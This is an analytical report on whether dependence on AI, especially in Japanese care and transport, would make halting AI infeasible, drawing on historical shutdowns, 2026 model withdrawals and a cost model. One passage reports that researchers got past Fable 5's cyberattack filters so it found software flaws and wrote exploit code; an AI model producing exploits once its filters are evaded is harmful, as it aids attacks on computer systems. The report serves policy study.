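In January 2020 the British government decided to keep Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, out of the core of the country's networks, where operators route calls and data. It also limited the company to 35 percent of the rest, mainly the equipment on masts. In May the United States restricted Huawei's access to American chip technology. Britain's cyber security agency concluded that it could no longer vouch for the company's future products, and in July the government barred operators from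 buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and ordered them to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

The date was close to what the operators had asked for. A few days before the announcement, executives of BT and Vodafone told a parliamentary committee that they needed at least five years and would prefer seven. BT's technology chief warned that removing everything within three years would cause blackouts for mobile customers across the country, because the same masts carried older services. The warning was credible, even though the companies had to pay for the change and so had an interest in asking for more time, because engineers had to visit thousands of masts and could not work on all of them at once without cutting people off.

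Ministers estimated that the 2020 restrictions would together cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. BT put its own share at about £500 million. The slower spread of 5G is a real loss, but most customers have probably not noticed it because they had never had the service.

Even with this much notice, the timetable slipped. When the government turned its policy into legal orders to 35 companies in October 2022, it moved the deadline for the network core from January to December 2023 because the pandemic and supply problems had delayed the work. BT still missed the new deadline. It had moved almost all of its core traffic by then, but some 2G and 3G services still ran through Huawei equipment. The orders kept the end of 2027 as the deadline for removing Huawei equipment from 5G masts, so in December 2026 operators had about a year left.

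A staged exit works only if the danger isn't immediate. Britain feared that Huawei equipment might one day become unreliable or help a hostile state, and it judged that it could accept that risk for another seven years. It could not have given airlines seven years to replace the Boeing 737 MAX. A government could follow the Huawei timetable if it found a weakness in care software that an attacker might someday exploit, but if the software were already failing to detect falls, care homes would need a substitute immediately.

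### What decided the outcomes

| Case | What stood in | How long the exit took | What the public noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese reactors | Thermal plants and lower demand | 14 months | Blackouts at first, then dearer electricity and hot rooms |
| 737 MAX | Older and leased aircraft | 3 days | Cancelled flights |
| Loran-C | GPS, the system it could have backed up | A single day, after most users had left | Nothing |
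| Huawei in 5G | Equipment from other suppliers | Seven and a half years, if the last deadline holds | Almost nothing |

Spare capacity mattered most, and hardly any of it had been set aside for a shutdown. TEPCO had extra power stations because it could not import much electricity. Airlines keep a few aircraft in reserve for breakdowns, and the ones they leased came from bankrupt competitors. British operators could turn to Ericsson and Nokia because those companies had been competing with Huawei for years. Loran-C was the only system whose main remaining value was as a backup, and a government closed it to save money. A country that wants to be able to halt AI may therefore get more help from spare capacity that exists for other reasons, such as rival suppliers and older products still in use, than from a dedicated reserve whose funding must be justified every year.

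Time to prepare could make up for some missing capacity. Japan had blackouts when it lost part of its electricity supply overnight, but none three years later when it ran without any reactors. But notice helps only if people act on it, and BT missed its deadline after nearly four years of warning.

Governments seem to have responded more to how visible the harm was than to how large it was. If He and Tanaka are even roughly right, saving power killed far more people in Japan each year than died in the two MAX crashes, yet Noda restarted Ohi because of the prospect of blackouts, not those deaths. By the same reasoning, a halt to AI in care homes would be harder to sustain if families could see the harm, such as when a resident fell and nobody came. A halt that made care slightly worse everywhere, with more restraints and bed sores, might cause more harm in total and meet less resistance.

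The predictions made before these halts were also unreliable. Officials expected a severe electricity shortage in the summer of 2012, but Japan avoided it. They also overestimated the freight crisis of 2024. In both cases they underestimated how much people would change their behaviour once they had to. This is a reason to give less weight to confident claims that a service could not survive without AI, but not to dismiss them. The energy-saving campaign also harmed older people, which few had predicted, and older people would suffer most of the harm from a halt in care too.

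### Where the comparison with AI fails

None of these systems had replaced workers who no longer exist. When Japan shut down its nuclear reactors, it fell back on other power stations, and the people who knew how to run them were still employed. TEPCO could restart its Yokosuka station after leaving it idle for a year, but employers can't keep a night worker who retired at 68 in reserve the same way.

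When regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, its pilots were immediately free to fly other aircraft, so the airlines were short of planes but not of crews. Switching off bed sensors doesn't free any staff to take over the monitoring, because nobody was needed to operate the sensors and the two night-shift workers are already on duty.

Replacement fuel was also easier to find than replacement care workers would be. Qatar and other exporters offered Japan more gas soon after the earthquake, but care workers from abroad need time to learn enough Japanese to understand a resident in pain. Electricity users also cut demand when asked to use 15 percent less, and a care home can't do the same. It can postpone baths and cleaning for a while, but residents will need help using the toilet as often as before.

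The comparison is closest for services that still have their human staff. A truck with a driver in the cab is in much the same position as an airline with spare 737s, and a nursing home that has sensors but has kept its usual night shift is in more or less the same position too. The comparison fits less well as staff leave and AI takes over work that nobody else is there to do.

Extra time would also help less if AI had to be replaced by workers from a shrinking population. Each extra year gave BT time to convert more masts, and the supply of replacement equipment did not shrink in the meantime. Japan's working-age population is on course to shrink by some 650,000 people a year. If Japan gave its care homes seven years to stop using AI, as Britain gave its operators to remove Huawei equipment, they would have time to train new staff, but they would be recruiting from a working-age population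 about 4.5 million smaller than at the start.

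## What has happened when AI was paused or withdrawn

In June 2026 the United States government forced the developer Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers lost access within hours. In November the driverless taxi company Waymo took its cars off American freeways, and Anthropic postponed training its next model. These cases are more relevant to the dependence argument than reactor shutdowns or aircraft groundings because they involved AI.

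### From limiting a model to deleting it

A developer that finds a fault in a model has many options short of shutting it down. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early framework for such incidents, sorts the possible responses into five kinds. The first four restrict who can use the model, how often they can use it, what it can do, or what they may use it for. The fifth is shutdown, which may mean taking the model off the market, cutting power to the computers that run it, or destroying the model. The paper treats an older version mainly as a fallback for customers while the newer one is unavailable.

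The table shows how each step might affect a care home that uses a general-purpose model to draft its records.

| Step | What the developer does | Effect on the care home |
|---|---|---|
| Limit users | Blocks some customers, or keeps only approved ones | None if the home is on the approved list, complete loss if it is not |
| Limit use | Caps the number of requests an hour | Delays at busy times, such as the end of a shift |
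| Limit functions | Filters some answers or bans some uses | None, unless the filter also catches ordinary medical notes |
| Restore an older version | Sends requests to an earlier model | Somewhat worse drafts |
| Suspend service | Takes the model offline but keeps it | Staff type the records until it returns |
| Delete the model | Destroys it | Staff need another model, or type the records for good |

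The milder steps matter because some users depend on the model. O'Brien and colleagues expected this dependence to grow as more people adopted AI and used it for more sensitive work. Customers, shareholders and possibly regulators would then press a developer to leave a faulty model running. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before anyone had built much on either. Withdrawing a model that many services relied on would be harder, and in some industries it could lead to deaths.

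They therefore advised developers to agree on fallbacks with customers in advance and write them into contracts. A hospital might stay on the approved list when everyone else lost access, or go back to an earlier model, ordinary software or human operators. They conceded that a customer could sign such a contract and still fail to keep a working backup. In an ageing society, relying on human operators is the weakest part of this advice, because a service that adopted AI to cover its vacancies has no staff to take over.

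The framework covers only models that customers reach through a service the developer controls. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. A care home with its own copy would be safe from a sudden withdrawal. But if the model turned out to be dangerous, a regulator would have to find every home running it.

Companies have since put many of the milder restrictions into practice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, describes staged releases, identity checks, access levels that vary by user, and automatic filters that respond based on how serious a problem seems. These measures aim to prevent misuse and dangerous behaviour by the models. None of the five main types of measure the forum lists is a backup for customers who lose access, so companies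 seem to have made more progress in learning how to restrict models than in preparing users for the restrictions.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong filters against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5, which has fewer filters, went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's filters. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

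On June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). Developers can evidently switch off a model easily when it runs on their own service.

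Fable 5's users had plenty of substitutes. Anthropic left all its other models running, as it announced that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and rivals such as OpenAI and Google offered their own. The consultancy Gartner, in *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026), advised businesses to choose their own replacement for each task rather than rely on Anthropic's automatic switch to older models, and to pause work that could not tolerate lower quality or different safety behaviour. Work that only a frontier model could do well enough might have to go back to people.

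Mythos 5 was harder to replace because it was better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, lost access, though one person familiar with the matter told Defense One, for *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), that the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. Government agencies, banks and businesses in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand also lost the withdrawn models, according to *U.S. Export Controls on AI Models Escalate*. Britain's AI Security Institute was among those locked out, but allies kept Mythos Preview, a version from April, as IBTimes UK reported in *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. (A US official later disputed the claim in that headline.)

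None of these accounts records an attack, an outage or an injury caused by the withdrawal. People mostly described harm they feared. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, and many of them warned that it could weaken the country's cyber defences, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories also argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, older Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi could do what had alarmed the government, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). That was a good argument against the order, but it also means that defenders who lost Fable 5 still had other tools for the same task.

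The lack of recorded harm is weak evidence that a withdrawal is safe. A software flaw that nobody found in June may cause no harm until somebody exploits it months later. Gartner also attributes the limited immediate impact to Fable 5 having been available for only three days. Few organisations could have replaced staff with it or redesigned a service around it in that time.

### Who got access back, and on what terms

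The models returned in stages. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government approved access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on June 26, and that Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. At the end of June, Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for partners in the United States and abroad.

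This resembles the approved list that O'Brien and colleagues had proposed, but their list was meant to protect customers whose work was critical to safety. The Commerce Department instead chose what it called "trusted partners", according to Tech Policy Press. A foreign hospital that badly needed a model could therefore wait longer for it than an American company that just found it useful.

The refusal step of the dependence argument assumes that the government deciding on a halt answers to the people who would suffer from it. That was not true of the June order, in which American officials cut off foreigners. If Japanese care homes came to depend on an American model, American officials could stop it with a similar order, without any Japanese minister's agreement. The homes' dependence would make the halt more harmful but no less likely. Japan's plan for a domestic model would reduce this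 risk, though Japanese ministers would then have to decide for themselves whether to halt it.

Anthropic did not withdraw the models voluntarily. Bove reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable 5, and an official described the export controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Customer dependence can hardly explain this resistance, since the model had been available for only three days. Anthropic thought the flaw too minor to justify a recall, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The case suggests that a company can have strong reasons to keep a model running long before anyone relies on it.

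When Fable 5 returned, it had a new filter that blocked the technique from Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often. As with Japan's reactors, the government asked for more than a repair. According to the Atlantic Council, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. But the process took 19 days, whereas the first Japanese reactors took years to restart.

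### When an older version can stand in

Since July, when a filter has blocked a request to Fable 5, Anthropic has sent that request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Fable 5 still handles the user's other requests. A care-record system could likewise use an older model for any task on which the new one had proved unreliable.

Going back to an older version helps only if that version lacks the same fault. When Anthropic tested other models, all of them, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration that had helped prompt the order. On that evidence, users who moved from Fable 5 to an older model kept access to the ability that had worried the government. O'Brien and colleagues had anticipated this and suggested also withdrawing earlier versions when it was unclear whether going back would help.

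An older model may also fail to work with software written for its successor. If it has a smaller limit on how much text it can take in at once, it will reject requests that exceed that limit. A care home that gives its software a resident's full medical history might then have to shorten the history, and whoever did that could leave out an allergy.

Even a smooth return to an older AI model can leave work undone if a service has cut its staff to match what the newer one can do. Suppose a benefits clerk can handle 150 cases a week with last year's model and 200 with this year's. If an office had let staff leave because of the improvement, going back would leave a quarter of its weekly cases unhandled. That is much better than losing AI altogether, but the backlog would grow every week until the office found more clerks.

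### What governments can now order

The Atlantic Council regards the main lesson of the Fable 5 case as the United States' lack of a clear public process for restricting a model already in use. It proposes requiring officials to produce a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to Congress within 48 hours. An emergency order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. An expiry date would help a care home plan its overtime, but 30 days would be too short to fix many faults, and the home could not assume that the order would lapse.

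Ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump had ordered a voluntary framework for government review of new models. The administration has since completed it, but the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the use of export controls in June turned the voluntary framework into licensing in practice. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the government has not published the framework, so it remains unclear which models it covers and whether companies may still share them with foreign governments. Foreign health ministries would need to know both to judge how secure their supply of AI models was.

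The European Commission has had the power to restrict a general-purpose AI model's access to the EU market since August 2, 2026, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Both EU and US officials can therefore stop a model from reaching customers, although the EU has a published law for this and the United States has relied on export controls.

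### Waymo's cars leave the freeway

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which regulates driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of the cars had entered a construction closure on US Route 101, and a separate incident on Highway 280 had involved highway patrol vehicles, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Despite that headline, the order applied only in California, and Waymo chose to stop its driverless freeway rides elsewhere while it examined how the cars were performing.

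Waymo had already tried to fix the problem in May, when it took its cars off all American freeways to update how they handled construction zones, as Tolomia (2026) reported in *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service*. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), published by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes how the cars could fail to recognise a construction zone, or could give too much priority to avoiding other hazards, and then drive into the zone at speed. By November the cars were entering closures again, so the earlier corrections had not been enough. The DMV's new restriction will stay until Waymo shows that it has dealt with the problem.

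The nationwide pause applied only to Waymo's freeway rides. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo carries passengers in 15 metropolitan areas but offered freeway rides in only some of them. In May, only San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami had them. On November 18, Fortune reported that the cars were still running on city streets, where they gave more than half a million rides a week.

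Waymo could keep most of its service because a taxi can usually reach its destination without using the freeway, though the trip takes longer. Passengers in a hurry could drive themselves or call a human driver. Waymo also owns all the cars affected by the defect, so it did not have to persuade thousands of owners to stop using them. The cars operate under a state permit, so the DMV could restrict their use on one type of road. The Commerce Department's order in June was far less precise because it cut off every foreign user, regardless of what they were using the models for.

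The same restriction would do much more damage to T2's planned service in Japan, because its trucks would drive themselves only on the motorway. T2 would then need human drivers for the longest part of each trip. Waymo said it would continue freeway testing with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). T2 would need far more drivers for a national freight service, and they would be harder to find than a few test drivers.

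Stopping the rides may also reduce safety. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which Fortune also reported, found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If the cars are as safe on freeways as they are overall, some passengers who switch to human drivers will face a higher risk. But an average over all roads is weak evidence about construction zones, where people work on foot close to traffic. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries before the DMV ordered the halt.

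Waymo has also paused all service in some cities, including Atlanta in May because of problems with flooded roads, and Dallas and Houston during severe weather. Residents still had other ways to travel. They would have found it much harder to get around if their city had let its bus and taxi services shrink because driverless cars were cheaper or because it could not find drivers.

### Delaying models that nobody uses yet

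On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. Anthropic wanted the time to improve security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). It also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei wrote that no particular incident had prompted the decision.

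Under either measure, current users keep the AI they have but might get improvements later. Those improvements may be valuable, especially if a newer model would correct a fault in the current one, but a six-week delay makes little difference to Japan's plan to cut the working time needed for care by a fifth by 2040.

The safety benefit of such a short delay may be small too. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, 2026) models it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, possibly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay. A much longer pause across many companies could do more for safety, but it would eventually affect services planned around better AI.

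### Would a ban on superintelligence reach care and transport?

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would pause the development of advanced AI and outlaw both AI far more capable than people and systems with certain "precursor" traits.

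The pause on development would leave existing services running, just as Anthropic's delay does, but the ban on precursors could apply to systems already in use, depending on their traits. Bed sensors that detect when a resident gets up and machines that help staff lift people are unlikely targets. Software that drives a car or truck is more capable, but it does one kind of task and is far from superintelligence.

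The ban is more likely to affect general-purpose models. If Reason's headline is right that it would cover today's AI, a care home might lose the model that drafts its records while its sensors kept working. Fable 5's users changed supplier in June, but the home could not, because the law would apply to every company's models with the same traits.

A Japanese nursing home could also be affected if its software used an American model, although Congress could not stop it from using a Japanese one. Casar's more recent priority is a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. It would target research at AI laboratories, and it would be hard to argue that a nursing home needs that research to care for its residents overnight.

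### Users who still had an alternative

The June and November orders count against the strongest version of the refusal step, that governments will not halt AI once people use it. The Commerce Department acted within days of Fable 5's release, over its developer's objections, and California acted even though Waymo's service was popular. But neither had to leave people without essential help. Officials have much less reason to hesitate when they know that programmers can use another model, or that passengers can take another road, than when they expect nursing homes to run out of staff.

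The halts were also short or partial. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and even a Japanese home that uses the relaxed staffing rule could probably manage that long without its sensors by using overtime. A halt that lasted six months or affected every home in the region would be harder to cover.

To test whether dependence on AI makes a pause infeasible, a halt would have to affect a service that had used AI for years, had let its staff shrink because of it, and had no other AI model to switch to. None of the halts in 2026 came close to meeting these conditions. Even Japan's relaxed staffing rule, which requires care homes to test how they work with the devices for at least three months, does not require them to test working without them.

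## What a halt would cost and what would lower the cost

No halt so far has removed AI from a service that had cut its staff because of it, so the cost of such a halt can only be a rough estimate. The estimate starts from two numbers. The first, a, is the share of a service's work that AI does. The second, f, is the fraction of that share that fallback capacity can recover, for instance through overtime or an older system. The work left undone is

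a × (1 − f)

If AI does 20 percent of the work in a care home and the staff can take back half of it, 10 percent of the work goes undone. A halt is worth its cost when

expected harm avoided > h × a × (1 − f) × T

Here T is how long the halt lasts, and h is the harm from leaving a given amount of work undone for a given time. Expected harm is a harm's size multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of 1,000 deaths counts as 100 deaths.

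The formula treats every hour of work as equally important, but staff who run short of time drop tidying first and feeding last. It therefore overstates the harm from a small shortage of hours and understates the harm from a large one.

### Japanese care in 2040

Japan's health ministry estimates that the country will need 2.72 million care workers in 2040, and it had 2.15 million in 2022. Suppose the workforce stays at that level and technology does everything the missing 570,000 people would have done. Then a is 0.57 ÷ 2.72, or about 21 percent. (The earlier figure of 540,000 came from the government's goal of saving 20 percent of working time, which would not quite close the gap.)

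Few halts would stop all of this technology at once. If only a share w of it stops, the work left undone is w × a × (1 − f).

| Fraction of lost work recovered (f) | All care technology stops | Half of it stops | One product stops that does a tenth of the technology's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 10.5% | 2.1% |
| 0.25 | 16% | 7.9% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 10.5% | 5.2% | 1.0% |
| 0.75 | 5.2% | 2.6% | 0.5% |

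Overtime is the quickest way to raise f. To replace all the technology, 2.15 million people would each have to work nearly 11 hours on top of a 40-hour week. Four extra hours each would recover 38 percent of the lost work, but few people could keep that up for months. Recruitment would be slower. The health ministry wanted the workforce to grow by 63,000 a year between 2022 and 2026, and the table below assumes that Japan keeps up that pace during the longest halt. The overtime hours in the table are guesses about what staff could sustain.

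| Length of a complete halt | Fallback | f | Work left undone | Total lost, in days of all care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 4 extra hours a week | 0.38 | 13% | 2 |
| Six months | 2 extra hours a week | 0.19 | 17% | 31 |
| Two years | 1 extra hour a week, plus recruits | 0.20 | 17% | 122 |

The six-month halt is 13 times as long as the two-week halt but loses about 17 times as much care, because the staff get tired. Even after two years, recruitment has only just made up for the lost overtime.

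These results depend on several assumptions, and some matter much more than others.

| Assumption | If it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Japan will need 2.72 million workers | Each 100,000 more or fewer changes a by about 3 percentage points |
| The workforce stays at 2.15 million | If it shrinks as fast as the working-age population, to 1.78 million, a becomes 35% |
| Technology fills the whole gap | If it fills half, a halt adds 10.5 points of undone work to the 10.5 already there |
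| All of that technology is AI | If half the savings come from assistants, hoists and ordinary software, a is 10.5% |
| One worker is as good as another | Losing the same number of hours at night does more harm |

The assumption of a steady workforce looks optimistic, because the health ministry's count of workers is already falling. ARC Watching (2025), a bulletin from the research arm of the chemical group Asahi Kasei, reports that home-visit services in both cities and mountain villages are already making fewer visits, mainly because they lack staff. Some care would therefore be missing even before a halt began.

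Counting all the savings as AI is an error in the opposite direction, and probably a larger one. In the ministry's trials, moving chores to assistants seems to have saved more time than the sensors did. The devices themselves still save little time. The ministry found that night monitoring saved an average of 17 minutes per night worker in 38 facilities, and record software saved about 6 minutes a shift in nine facilities. Even if one worker gained both in the same eight-hour shift, the saving would be only about 5 percent. For AI to do 21 percent of all care by 2040, it would have to take over physical work that no device on sale can do alone.

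### How much harm undone care does

The hardest number to estimate is h. The best evidence comes from Denmark, where the government accidentally created a shortage of nurses. In 1994 it began offering parents up to a year of leave for each child aged eight or under. Many nurses took the leave, and hospitals and nursing homes could not replace them.

Friedrich and Hackmann (2017), in *The Returns to Nursing*, compared counties that lost many nurses with counties that lost fewer, before and after the change. Nurse employment fell 12 percent overall. Over the first three years, deaths among nursing-home residents aged 85 or over rose 13 percent. In absolute numbers, the country had 1,200 fewer nurses and 1,700 more deaths a year.

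The published version, Friedrich and Hackmann (2021), estimates that nursing homes lost 10 percent of their nurses. According to Medical Xpress' *Generous parental leave leads to staff shortages, nursing home deaths* (2021), it also estimates that each 1 percent fall in nurses raised the death rate in this age group by 1.9 percent. A 10 percent fall would then mean about 19 percent more deaths, well above the first estimate. The size of the effect is uncertain, but both versions find a large one.

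Hospitals also lost nurses, but the researchers found no rise in deaths there. Doctors make most hospital decisions, and the hospitals could also delay new technology and send some patients elsewhere. In a nursing home, a nurse is often the one who notices that a resident is getting worse and calls for help. After the nurses left, the sickest residents went to hospital less often, and more of them died of heart and lung conditions that a hospital could have treated. This is directly relevant to monitoring devices, which mainly alert staff when something changes.

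The Danish homes lost licensed nurses, whereas most of the people Japan lacks are care workers, so it would be a mistake to multiply Japan's 21 percent by 1.9 and predict 40 percent more deaths. Denmark's nursing assistants, whose jobs are closer to those of Japan's care workers, also took leave in large numbers, but employers fully replaced them with new trainees and people from other occupations. So the study does not show what happens when a home runs short of assistants.

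To illustrate the formula with an invented value of h, suppose each percentage point of care left undone for a month causes 100 deaths across Japan. A one-month halt with f at 0.38 would leave 13 percent of care undone and cause 1,300 deaths. Given a one-in-ten chance that the fault behind the halt would cause a disaster, halting would be justified only if the disaster would kill more than 13,000 people. With f at 0.75, the halt would cause about 520 deaths and the threshold would drop to 5,200, so better fallback capacity makes a halt both less harmful and justified in more cases.

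### Dependence makes faults worse too

A higher a makes stopping more expensive, but it also means AI does more of the work, so a fault in it can do more damage.

Suppose a fault spoils a fraction q of the AI's work, and each spoiled piece does k times as much harm as leaving that piece undone. Over the same period, the two choices cost:

- keep running: h × a × q × k × T
- stop: h × a × (1 − f) × T

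Both contain h, a and T, which cancel. Stopping is better whenever

q × k > 1 − f

Whether to halt depends on how bad the fault is and how much of the work people can take back, not on the share of work that AI does. The factor k can be well above 1, because staff who trust a sensor do not go and look when it is silent. If k is 10 and the software misses one fall in a hundred, a home should switch the software off only if it can recover more than 90 percent of the work. With the same k, if the software misses one fall in ten, the home should switch it off even with very little fallback.

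Heavy reliance on AI for care therefore gives a country no special reason to tolerate AI that provides poor care. Dependence can still change the decision by lowering f, because staff leave or forget the old routine.

The result changes when the danger lies outside the service. If a general-purpose model helps criminals attack banks, withdrawing it protects the banks by the same amount whether or not care homes use it, but the loss to the care homes rises with a. Dependence therefore weakens the case for a halt when the danger is of this kind, as it is for most of the worries about frontier models.

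Faults also spread further when many users share a system. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that systems built on the same models, data or instructions can make the same errors at the same time. A fault in ordinary software spread quickly on July 19, 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The company withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, and some airlines and hospitals took days to recover.

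A care system could fail like this without anyone ordering a halt, and the staff would face the same undone work with no notice. Fallback capacity therefore also protects against breakdowns and cyberattacks, which are probably more common than safety halts.

### Why a government may refuse a justified halt

Suppose a fault has a 5 percent chance of killing 20,000 people, and the halt needed to fix it will certainly kill 500. Waiting would cause 1,000 expected deaths, so the halt is the better choice. But in 19 cases out of 20 the disaster would not have happened anyway. In those cases, a minister who ordered the halt would have to explain 500 deaths without being able to point to any lives saved, while a minister who did nothing would look sensible.

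The 500 would also be frail people with families. A minister would have to order the halt on a specific date, so reporters could connect every fall that week to that minister's decision. The Danish leave policy had no such link to individual deaths, and researchers were still working out its toll two decades later. If the system keeps running and a fault kills people, the minister can share the blame with the developer.

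Ageing adds to this pressure. In the projections the health ministry uses, people aged 65 or over make up 35 percent of Japan's population in 2040. Many of them and their children will have a direct interest in keeping care running. They would have an equal interest in avoiding a disaster, but the public cannot see the victims of a disaster that has not happened yet.

A government is not certain to refuse a halt. Unusually, voters had already seen the danger at Fukushima by the time the reactors stopped. A government might also halt AI quickly if the first victims of a fault were themselves care-home residents. Refusal is most likely when the evidence is a laboratory test or an expert warning and the people who would suffer from the halt are easy to identify.

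### What the polls say about slowing down

Public opinion seems to favor slowing AI development, at least in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults in which 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. The share who said too fast was 76 percent among Democrats and 54 percent among Republicans. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

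Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, compared five surveys because the wording of a question can change such results. In the Pew survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited, and 37 percent chose the middle option. The negative group was larger than the positive group in all five surveys, though its size varied with the question.

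These answers are good evidence that a pause in developing new models could be popular, but much weaker evidence about support for withdrawing AI that people already use. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still object when a parent's care home switches off its sensors. Worry and use evidently go together, since Gallup found that people in wealthy countries with many daily users of AI tended to fear more for the future (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

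A more useful poll question would state what people would lose in a halt. For example, pollsters could ask whether people would accept a month of fewer night checks for a relative to avoid a one-in-twenty chance of a much larger disaster. They would also need to survey people in Japan, where far more people will soon have a relative in care.

Distrust is another obstacle. In Labow's poll, 39 percent thought neither American party could be trusted to handle AI well. People who distrust the government may want AI to slow down and still doubt a minister who says a particular halt is necessary.

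### Measures and the terms they change

A government that wants to keep the option of a halt can change any term in w × a × (1 − f). The costs below are rough estimates based on the average care worker's pay in fiscal 2024, which ARC Watching puts at 303,000 yen a month including bonuses, or about 3.6 million yen a year.

| Measure | What it changes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing floor | Limits a | 3.6 million yen a year in pay for each worker kept |
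| Call-in staff | Raises f for days or weeks | Little until a home calls them, then their wages |
| Drills | Raise f by keeping skills fresh | About 200,000 yen a year per home for one night a month |
| Continuity plan | Raises f in the first days | Staff time |
| Retained older version | Lowers w | Maintenance, security updates and some training |
| Several suppliers | Lower w | Smaller discounts and more training |
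| Exit plan | Raises f and shortens the changeover | Staff time and testing |

**Staffing floors** already exist, but Japan's are too low to limit dependence much. Special nursing homes average one worker for every two residents, and the law requires one for every three. The average home could cut a third of its staff and still comply, which is more than the 21 percent in the 2040 calculation. A floor would limit dependence more if it were based on how many workers a home needs with its devices switched off. That would be expensive, though the extra staff may be worth having even if a halt never happens. Medical Xpress reports that in Denmark the nurses cost $17,600 for each year of life they saved, which is cheap by the standards health systems apply to new drugs.

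**Call-in staff** suit short halts. Homes that use Japan's relaxed staffing rule must already keep a list of call-in staff, and extending the requirement to every home with monitoring devices would cost little. But neighbouring homes may list the same people. If one worker is on three homes' lists, a fault that affects all three leaves two of them without that worker. A city could find these overlaps in advance by comparing the lists.

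### Practising without the AI

Drills maintain the skills that staff would need in a halt. Park and colleagues simulated this effect with their model of skill loss, in which skill ranges from 0 (no ability) to 1 (full competence). With very capable AI and no required practice, average skill settled at 0.159. It settled at 0.305 when people had to do a fifth of their tasks without AI, and at 0.528 when they had to do two-fifths. In the model, one AI-free day a week reduces that day's output by about 20 percent, or the week's output by 4 percent.

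The paper presents the first improvement as 92 percent more skill, which is correct, but skill still reached only 0.305, less than a third of full competence. The model also assumes AI that can do nearly everything a person can. Care workers still do most of their work by hand, so a care home would probably need far less practice than the model suggests. The simulations do support the general point that skill is lowest when the AI never fails, because people then have no reason to practise.

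A care home could run a drill without putting anyone at risk. One night a month, the sensors would stay on but only a supervisor would see the alerts, while the other staff did the old rounds. The 200,000 yen would pay for an extra worker to cover the additional walking. The supervisor could step in if somebody fell and would record how many alerts the rounds had missed or found late. After a few months, the home would have its own measurement of f, which nobody in Japan now collects.

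The government could easily pay for monthly drills. Its supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 set aside 22 billion yen for care technology and related support, according to the health ministry. Five percent of that would fund the drills in 5,500 homes for a year. Incentives currently work against preparing for a halt. Under a separate subsidy scheme, providers can have at least three-quarters of the cost covered instead of half if they meet conditions that include making their staffing more efficient. The ministry could add a condition that they show they can get through a night without the devices.

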